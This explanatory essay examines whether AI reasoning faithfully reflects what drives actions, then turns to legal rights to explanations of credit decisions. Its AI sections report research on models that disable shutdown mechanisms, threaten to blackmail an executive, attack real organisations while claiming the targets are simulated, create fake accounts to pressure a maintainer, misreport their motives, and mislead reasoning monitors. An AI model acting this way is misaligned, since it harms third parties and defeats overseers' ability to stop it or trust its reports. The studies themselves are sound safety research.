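Researchers often test for omissions by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the remark makes the model choose B more often and the chain of thought never mentions the professor, the written reasoning has left out a cause. Earlier studies had found this pattern, and *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) then examined how an unmentioned hint affects the answer.

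Researchers asked a fairly small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, each question 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its first sentence under the question, without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times. Then they did the same with the first two sentences, and so on to the end.

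The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the hinted reasoning, and the rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. A reader looking for a single false step would therefore be unlikely to find one. One visible trace of the hint was that the word "Wait", which these models tend to write when they are about to reconsider, appeared 30% less often.

Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The written reasoning does help to produce the answer, but the hint has already influenced the reasoning. The study can't show how common this is, because the researchers selected questions where the hint worked and chains of thought that didn't mention it.

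The same thing can happen when a model makes decisions about people. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. The researchers gave it the same résumé under stereotypically Black or white, female or male names. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified made rejection more likely, and the name affected how often the model wrote various sentences that influenced its decision. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such reasoning. A candidate who read that she was overqualified might learn the real cause of her rejection, but not why the model described her that way.

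### Which sentences change the action

The opposite mistake is to cite a reason that made no difference. Macar and colleagues tested for it with a scenario that Anthropic researchers devised, in which an AI agent at a company learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and their reasoning often includes sentences about the importance of their own survival.

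The team took four reasoning models and collected 20 chains of thought from each that ended in blackmail. From every sentence, they had the model write the rest again 100 times. Simply deleting a sentence is not enough, because the model may make the same point two sentences later. So they kept resampling until the content stayed away, and compared the outcomes of those runs with the outcomes when the sentence was present. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

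D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)],

where a ranges over outcomes such as explicit blackmail, a veiled threat or accepting replacement, P gives their probabilities without the content and Q their probabilities with it. The divergence is zero if the content makes no difference.

Sentences about self-preservation had a measured effect of about 0.001 to 0.003, which would correspond to a shift of roughly two to four percentage points if there were only two, equally likely outcomes. They were also the easiest sentences to remove, usually taking one to four attempts. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the talk of survival is mostly rationalisation after the fact.

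That is a reasonable conclusion about the sentences, but it doesn't settle whether self-preservation drives the blackmail. The scenario still told the model that it was about to be replaced, and the model could respond to that without writing about it. In the original experiments, most models still blackmailed the executive after the researchers removed every obvious conflict with the company except the planned replacement. To test the motive, a researcher would have to remove the threat of replacement and leave the affair in place.

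Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains of thought had little effect on the outcome. Sentences that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail completely. The models tended to overwrite text that didn't fit, or to continue as if it weren't there. If editing a model's reasoning by hand changes nothing, the idea may be irrelevant to the action, or the edit may not have affected the reasoning that followed.

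### Models that avoided a shutdown

In July 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported an action that several explanations seemed to fit. Models were solving a short series of maths problems when they received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer they were running on. Some disabled or altered the shutdown mechanism and finished the problems, as OpenAI's o3 did in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sometimes interfered, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

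The models may have acted to keep themselves running, or to finish the maths, which the shutdown would have prevented. They may also have been trying to follow instructions, when nobody had told them whether solving the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. All three explanations fit the 79 runs, but they predict different results in other experiments.

| Change to the experiment | Self-preservation | Completing the task | Unclear priority |
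|---|---|---|---|
| The shutdown comes after the task is finished | Still resists | Complies | Complies |
| The instructions say that allowing shutdown comes first | Still resists | Resists if the drive to finish outweighs the instruction | Complies |
| The instructions add that the model will never run again | Resists more | No change | No change |

Palisade also asked the models to explain themselves. Many admitted the interference and said they had needed to finish the task. Some misreported what had happened, and one said it had followed the developer's instructions to override the shutdown, when it had been instructed to allow the shutdown.

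Other models gave a more respectable reason. OpenAI trains its models to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and the request to allow shutdown had come in the user's message. The models often reported that they had ignored the request in favour of the developer's instructions. If that was their reason, moving the request into the developer's message should have made them comply more often. It made them comply less often, so this explanation was probably a rationalisation.

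### The Google DeepMind re-examination

Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team then built a similar experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model went straight to the next problem, which triggered the shutdown.

| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
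| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

In the top row, Gemini complied in 7% of runs. Many of the other 93% counted as non-compliance because it tried to submit its answers early, save its work or look around first, not because it sabotaged the shutdown. In the lower rows, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs with either version of the priority instruction, and they also complied every time when the shutdown came after the task.

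The bottom row is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation, because a model with that drive would have as much reason to resist after the last problem as before it. That row doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations, which both predict compliance once the task is done. The third row favours the unclear-priority explanation, at least for these models and this wording.

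Palisade had also tried to make the priority explicit, with less success. In one prompt, it told models to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", and codex-mini, an OpenAI coding model, still prevented it in 47% of runs. That wording leaves little doubt about which instruction comes first, so confusion over priorities can't easily explain codex-mini's behaviour. The Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own experiment and found that they worked less well than the prompts it had written. The team took this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to wording.

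*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), a later and much larger Palisade study, reports the same sensitivity. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish a simple task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were consistently less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

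### What the two sides still disagree about

Palisade's researchers replied that they agreed the behaviour came largely from a drive to complete the task, and that they had never attributed it to a general survival drive. They added that some models still showed the behaviour when told that shutdown took priority. They also argued that a researcher who tries enough prompts can make almost any behaviour appear or disappear, so readers need to know how long the researcher searched. Palisade found the original effect on roughly its second attempt.

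The evidence on self-preservation is also more mixed than the Google DeepMind table suggests. When Palisade warned models that they would never run again, every model it tested resisted shutdown substantially more. Neither of the other explanations predicts this, because an ordinary shutdown would interrupt the maths just as much. A similar warning had no effect in Google DeepMind's test, but the instructions there told the model to put shutdown first, and it was already complying 100% of the time. A weak preference for survival could affect behaviour only when the instructions leave room for it. However, Palisade's warning is melodramatic and may have made the models treat the situation as fiction.

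An experiment could help separate these possibilities. Its four versions would have clear or unclear priorities, each with and without the warning. A fifth version, with unclear priorities and an equally dramatic warning about something unrelated to the model, would show how much of the effect was due to how dramatic the warning was.

Another researcher presented the exercise to the models as a scoring rule. They earned points for solving problems until a shutdown notice arrived, and after that only for allowing the shutdown. Across four set-ups, OpenAI models resisted shutdown once in 400 runs. When the researcher added a line much like "you will never run again", they resisted four times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researcher argued that these models behave as if someone were going to grade them, and that something that gives way whenever the task requires it is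 hardly a survival instinct. This argument counts against a strong survival drive but doesn't rule out a weak one.

A separate dispute is whether "it only wanted to finish the task" is a reassuring explanation. Some critics of the Google DeepMind interpretation answered that AI safety researchers had worried about exactly this reasoning for years. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off, so a system could resist shutdown without valuing its survival for its own sake. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that it matters a great deal whether the goal comes from the instructions or from training, because developers who can set a model's goals in its instructions can also instruct it to give shutdown priority. The experiments show that instructions often work in this setting, but nobody in this exchange had tested a model that was deliberately trained to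 have a competing goal.

### Weighing the goal against the harm

The shutdown experiments changed the instructions and the timing but kept the same dull task. If the behaviour comes from a drive to complete the task, it should increase when the task is more important.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested a similar prediction about more serious harms. They tested one older open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in *goal-harm conflicts*, where the model must either do something harmful, such as blackmail, to protect a goal it has been given, or refuse and give up the goal.

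They first had the model compare goals in pairs, judging which would be worse to lose, and then harms in pairs, judging which was more severe. From these answers they gave each goal and each harm a position on a scale. They then asked the model to choose between harm and refusal in a single word, and used the probabilities of the two answers to calculate the log-odds of harm. A simple formula predicted the result:

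log-odds of harm = a + b × (importance of goal) + c × (severity of harm),

with b positive and c negative. It accounted for more than half of the variation among conflicts left out of the fitting. Replacing a goal with a more important one moved the model towards harm by a predictable amount. This is better evidence that the goal matters than a single case of blackmail, which would look much the same if the model had merely been imitating a thriller.

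The study also shows that a low rate of harmful actions can have two different explanations. Jaipersaud and Creager write the rate as the share of runs in which the model either takes the harmful action or refuses, multiplied by the share of those runs in which it takes the harmful action. A rate of 5% could mean that the model reached this choice in every run and refused in 95% of them, or that it reached the choice in only 10% of runs and took the harmful action in half of those.

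In the simulated office tasks, the model acted harmfully less often when it had to find out more for itself. These low rates came mostly from runs in which it neither acted harmfully nor refused. A developer who mistook them for refusals might underestimate how often a more capable model would act harmfully after reading all its email.

### When the test reached real systems

The shutdown experiments put nobody outside the laboratory at risk, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed cases where Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the tests left them connected.

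Anthropic at first explained these incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet they were using was simulated. In September 2026, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It acknowledged that it had relied on what Claude said and "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". The assessment adds a fourth incident but analyses only the first three in depth.

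In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. It may have attacked because it honestly mistook the outside systems for part of the exercise. Alternatively, it may have been set on completing the exercise, and this goal biased its reasoning about whether the systems were real. If the mistake was honest, better evidence that the systems were real should have reduced the attacks. If the goal biased its reasoning, that evidence might have changed only what the model wrote.

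Anthropic reran the model from just before it committed to the upload, adding clues that the internet was real. The share of runs in which its reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

Other results count against the explanation that the model made an honest mistake. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way. When researchers paused the run near the point where the model committed to the upload and asked about real-world effects, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged them. That share was close to zero by the time the model published the package, and rose to about 40% after the software condensed the model's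 history into a summary.

The belief still made some difference. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with the original upload, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the model could take the fact into account, but only when it could not explain it away.

The model's recent actions also affected its behavior. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped it immediately in 90% of runs when nothing came after the reminder, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it also influenced how the model interpreted new evidence.

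Mythos 5 may instead have known that the systems were real and deliberately written that they were simulated. Anthropic found only weak support for this. The model acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note (27% of answers, compared with 13%). Tools that translate a network's internal activity into words also sometimes produced statements that the environment was real while the model was writing that it was simulated. But these tools can produce false statements, and Anthropic treats their results as inconclusive.

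### The UK replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Here, too, it had written that the people it was targeting were simulated.

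In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI in a closed simulation. They took the summary of the agent's work so far, added statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet, and let the agent continue. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be harmful and whether it was allowed.

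With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking was harmful and out of bounds, but even with sixteen it still attacked in every run. This result seriously weakens the honest-mistake explanation, which predicts that attacks become less frequent as the model's answers change.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the sixteen statements, the model attacked in three of 25 runs, which is still a lot given that it had just read the prohibition. Similarly, in the shutdown experiments, instructions about priority changed behaviour far more reliably than raising the stakes did.

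The gap between what Mythos 5 did and how it answered when asked could be due to inattention rather than biased reasoning. Asking whether an attack would harm someone raises the subject of harm, which may not have come up while the model was working. Across the models in the replay, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

Anthropic's follow-up questions make simple inattention a less convincing explanation. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, usually as a hedge, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or cut back its actions in only 7%, even though the question had drawn its attention to the possible harm. These answers came from the other incident, so the case against inattention would be stronger if AISI asked the same questions in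 its own replay.

The two investigations also seem to conflict, since a single clear line stopped the original attack in Anthropic's experiment, but sixteen statements failed to stop it in AISI's. Where and when the information appeared may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, before the model had committed to the upload. AISI put its statements in a summary of earlier work, when the model was about to submit the malicious code. Testing the same sentence in both places at both stages could show whether this explanation is right.

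Believing a model's stated reasons can cause oversight to fail. Anthropic tested new monitors on records of the main incidents. The monitors read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage and recklessness, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

### Where rerunning can mislead

All of these investigations use the same method. The researchers state the rival explanations, find a situation where those explanations predict different actions, create it by changing one thing, and rerun the agent enough times to see a difference. Changing only one thing is hard. Google DeepMind's priority instruction also told Gemini to keep asking for the next problem, because the model sometimes stopped without doing anything, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may have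 come from correcting that misinterpretation.

Similarly, moving an instruction from the user's message to the system prompt changes both its authority and its distance from the latest text. Since reminders to Mythos 5 lost their effect within a few turns, distance might explain part of Palisade's odd result. This is only a guess, because Palisade's model and task were both different.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in 33% of its non-compliant runs when it had no instruction to allow shutdown, and in 89% when it had one. If it treated the notice as part of the puzzle, its behaviour is little evidence of what it would do in a real shutdown. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay because it recognised the simulation too often. They also suspect that Claude Opus 5.5, one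 of the best-behaved models, did well partly because it recognised that its conduct was being tested.

This problem affects both good and bad results, because a model may behave better than usual if it suspects a test and worse if it thinks no real people are involved. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. That seems right, given that models in these incidents wrote the same thing while attacking real systems.

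The measured gap between what models say and what they do also depends on the question they are asked. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in situations where they said doing so would cause harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

Even a well-supported explanation may apply to only one model. In Anthropic's assessment, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was a permitted target because it shared a name with the fictional one. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to go ahead when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack, whereas clues that the situation was real had done little to stop Mythos 5.

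In the third incident, an internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company's name, which looked like good judgement. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. This rose to 100% when its reasoning began with a statement that the environment was real, and to 14% with a neutral opening. It fell to zero when the opening said that everything was simulated. So for this model, what it wrote about its surroundings did affect what it did. When Anthropic also gave the model a way to abandon the task without penalty, it used that option every time within four turns of losing its original target.

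## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Someone who is refused a loan can't rerun the lender's system the way the researchers who investigated Mythos 5 could, so what she learns depends mostly on what the law requires others to tell her. Laws differ on whether the explanation must cover the model's output, the system's role in the decision, or the decision itself.

Suppose that the applicant's estimated default risk of 22% came from a credit agency's model. The lender's software compared it with a cut-off of 20% and recommended refusing the loan. A loan officer, who nearly always follows the software's recommendation, then refused it.

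### When a score counts as a decision

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may fully automate a decision that significantly affects someone only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". At first sight, neither rule covers this refusal, because the agency only produced a number and a human made the decision.

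In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected a similar argument. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When OQ asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and added that its clients made the actual decisions.

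The CJEU saw that this would leave OQ without a way to get the information. The agency would have no duty to disclose it, and the lender, which might have that duty, generally wouldn't have the information. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was insufficient.

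A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) a week later found it less clear that a score can be a decision, and noted that the CJEU had relied on the German court's description of what lenders do. Oddly, this means that if banks started to treat the score as one consideration among many, SCHUFA could run the same model on the same people and no longer be making decisions about them. But a score that nobody uses does no harm, so this result is hard to avoid if the aim is to protect people from what happens to them.

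The judgment helps our applicant only partly. She can now make the agency explain the 22%, but the agency may not know the lender's cut-off. The same score would have got her the loan in February, when the cut-off was 23.1%. She would have to ask the lender about the cut-off, and if the officer's involvement is more than a formality, the lender can say that its own decision wasn't solely automated.

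### What "meaningful information" has to contain

CK, an Austrian customer, wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator turned her down because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed indicated that her credit was very good.

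The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) established that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation therefore has to be faithful, in the sense used earlier for language-model agents. An account based on equal weighting might be clear and plausible, but it would explain a good score, and the operator had refused CK because of a bad one. If the Vienna court confirmed this discrepancy, the agency would have to explain it.

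An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to get the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earn the same value. The CJEU instead required an explanation that lets the person understand which of her data the system used and how, even if the system is complex. It held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

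The right exists to let people contest the decision, and the court reasoned that they can't do so properly without understanding the reasons for it. But the "result" in the judgment can be a credit profile. An agency could tell our applicant that her estimated risk would have been 12% with an average income, and she still wouldn't know whether 12% was low enough for this lender.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

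The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring an explanation of the action. *Article 86*, which the European Commission publishes online through its AI Act Service Desk, gives people a right to an explanation that covers both "the role of the AI system" in reaching a decision and the "main elements" of the decision itself. The *deployer*, the organisation using the system, must provide this explanation. In this case, the deployer is the lender.

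The right covers decisions based on output from the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so a lender can't refuse to explain it on the grounds that a loan officer was involved.

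Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer organisations, notes that Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. The phrase "to the extent" arguably allows both rights to apply. The credit agency would explain its score under the GDPR, and the lender would explain how it used the score under Article 86.

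The right's start date is hard to determine, but on the plain text, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. That was the Act's general date of application, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the amendments known as the AI Omnibus left it unchanged. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains those amendments, postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for Annex III systems, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

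However, the rule that makes Annex III systems "high-risk" is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could argue that no system legally has that status until December 2027, so nobody can have a right that depends on it. An applicant could reply that the Annex already lists credit scoring and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 but didn't. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the official reasons for the amendments, partly supports the applicant. The stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and a lender needs neither to explain why it refused a loan.

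Under the Official Journal text, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems in use before the postponed date only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. Read literally, the rule for existing systems could exempt, perhaps indefinitely, a private lender that installed its software in 2025 and leaves the design unchanged. A court might read the exemption as covering only the technical duties in Chapter III, but the wording is broader.

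### The American list of reasons

Since the 1970s, the United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score.

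The official commentary on Regulation B makes this duty fairly light. It doesn't require a specific number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. If the lender used a scoring system, its reasons must relate to factors that the system scored. The lender's profit margin isn't one of those, so our applicant wouldn't learn that she was refused in March partly because the margin had fallen.

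The commentary also describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below applicants in general. For Loan 1 in the Lending Club study, for example, changing the comparison from the average applicant to a similar approved one removed the loan amount as an explanation and left only income. Two lenders using the same model could therefore both follow the commentary and give the same person different reasons.

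In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, issued a circular stating that the duty to give reasons applies even when a lender's algorithms are too complex to explain. Congress put that duty in the statute, so it doesn't depend on the circular. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed to narrow the parts of Regulation B on indirect discrimination, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, but its proposal left the duty to give reasons in place.

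### Three explanations of one refusal

Here is what the applicant might receive under each rule. Her importance weights are 7 percentage points for income and 5 for loan amount, measured from an average applicant's risk of 10%.

| Rule | Explanation | What the weights leave out |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, from the credit agency | "We estimated a 22% chance that you would default, based on your income and the size of the loan. With an average income, the estimate would have been 12%. With an average loan, it would have been 14%." | The two alternative estimates |
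| Article 86, from the lender | "Our software compared a credit agency's estimate of your risk, 22%, with our limit of 20%, and recommended a refusal. A loan officer accepted the recommendation. Your low income and the size of the loan raised your estimated risk. We had lowered our limit from 23.1% at the end of February because we now earn less on each loan." | The recommendation, the officer, the limit and the reason it changed |
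| Regulation B, from the lender | "The principal reasons were your income and the amount of credit requested." | Nothing |

The American letter contains little more than the names of the two features, which is less than the list of weights contains. However, lenders must send it without waiting for a court to define "meaningful".

The Article 86 letter is the most useful of the three, but it also depends most on a generous reading. A lender could argue that the limit is general policy and not one of the "main elements" of this decision. Accepting that argument would be poor policy, because the limit is the only reason Carla got the loan in February and this applicant didn't get it in March. BEUC wants EU guidelines on what deployers must disclose, and argues that the explanation should include the system's purpose, the specific data it used and how it reached the outcome.

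### When a person makes the decision

The letter above says that an officer accepted the recommendation, but not why. If she followed it out of habit, an explanation of the software covers most of the decision. But she might have read the file, noticed that the applicant's employer was laying people off, and refused the application for that reason. An explanation of the software would then tell the applicant why it recommended refusal, but not why the officer refused.

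Asking the officer may not settle this because, like the woman with the rich aunt, she may have two good reasons, act on only one, and not know which. The commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons for a personal judgement to relate to what the decision-maker reviewed. This excludes anything she never saw, but it still allows a reason based on something she saw and ignored.

A lender could measure the software's role with an experiment. Suppose it takes 200 similar files on which the software would recommend refusal, and shows officers the recommendation for 100 of them, chosen at random. If the officers refuse 90 of those and 45 of the other 100, about half of the 90 refusals were due to the recommendation. The lender still couldn't tell an individual applicant whether the recommendation caused her refusal, but it would have a much better basis for describing "the role of the AI system"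 than a statement that an officer makes the final decision.

Giving the officer an explanation along with the recommendation may not help her judge when to overrule it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the accuracy of the final decisions any more than displaying the AI's confidence did.

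*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports a more encouraging result. People solved mazes with advice from an AI. Explanations made them less likely to accept wrong advice on hard mazes, where checking the answer unaided took a lot of effort, but made no difference on easy ones. The paper argues that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that an explanation helps if it reduces that effort.

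This seems the best way to reconcile the two studies, but it is discouraging for lending. Anyone can see at a glance whether a path drawn through a maze reaches the exit. Learning that income contributed 7 points doesn't help an officer check whether the applicant will repay, which nobody will know for years. An explanation of the *recommendation* would at least give the officer something to check. If she learns that the applicant is 2 points over a limit that changed last month, she can consider whether that is a good reason to turn this person away.

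In a 2024 experiment, contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's choice with the one the user would probably have made, improved people's own decision-making skills more than ordinary explanations did. This benefit is different from knowing better when to rely on the AI, but it matters if an officer is supposed to act as a check on the software.

### Advice that nobody can follow

Both the CJEU's suggestion and the American list lead the applicant to think about what she could change. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) criticise this in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, mainly because a change in a feature may not correspond to anything a person can do. For example, the applicant cannot directly raise her income by $9,000. Actions that might raise it, such as changing jobs, can also alter other features. A new job resets her time with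 her employer, which many lenders also consider.

They also object to how the software decides which changes are small. It may compare $5,000 of income with two years of credit history by how much each varies in the data, but that is a poor guide to which is harder for a given person. The advice also depends on the model staying the same while the applicant follows it, and it leaves out effects on the rest of her life. If she takes a second job and the lender's margin falls again before she reapplies, the extra work may not get her the loan.

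Researchers have replied by trying to improve the advice. The penalties used by Fernández-Loría and colleagues can exclude features that nobody can change. In *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera go further and recommend actions instead of feature values, using a causal model to work out what else each action would change. This answers the objection about the new job if someone knows how income, employment and debt affect each other, but lenders rarely do. Barocas and colleagues also point out that a lender would have to learn much more about people's lives to know what is feasible for them, which is uncomfortable when the advice is meant to support their autonomy.

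I think a better reply is that advice is only one use of a counterfactual. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who popularised these explanations in 2017, also wanted them to help people understand and contest decisions. An applicant can't act on the advice in "You would have got the loan if you were ten years younger", but it could be the most valuable sentence in the letter if she takes it to a lawyer. A system that filters out every unchangeable feature would hide it. So the lender should probably keep two lists, one of changes the applicant could realistically make and one of the facts that decided her case.

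### What fuller disclosure costs

The most common objection to longer explanations, that people won't read them, has some merit. In Winikoff's study, full explanations sometimes made people less confident in a system than no explanation at all, and the CJEU ruled out detailed descriptions of every step for much the same reason. But the Article 86 letter above is only four sentences long, in fairly ordinary English. The risk of overload is a reason to choose a letter's contents carefully and give the rest to anyone who asks, but it doesn't justify leaving out the cut-off.

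Gaming is a more serious worry for some systems than for others. If a bank tells a fraudster that it flagged his payment because it exceeded $500, he will send $499. An applicant who learns that her loan was too large and asks for less also changes her behaviour to get past the rule, but the lender now has less to lose. The risk depends on whether the change makes the person a better borrower or only makes her look like one. Lenders can fairly safely disclose a feature when changing it makes the applicant a better borrower. If a feature is easy to fake, it may be better to stop relying on it than to hide it.

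Trade secrets are the hardest of the three, partly because the cut-off and the margin are often what a lender most wants to hide. A competitor could also submit many invented applications and learn a lot from the counterfactuals, since each one shows roughly where the line between acceptance and refusal lies. But the CJEU doesn't accept secrecy as a reason to refuse all information. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a general rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

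This procedure could also help check whether the explanation is true, which the applicant cannot do from any letter. The expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed giving CK the scores that the same calculation had produced for other people over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account against them. Those people have their own right to privacy, but an authority or court can examine the scores without showing them to her, and can find out whether the agency's "equal weighting" would have produced the score that led to her being refused a €10 phone contract.
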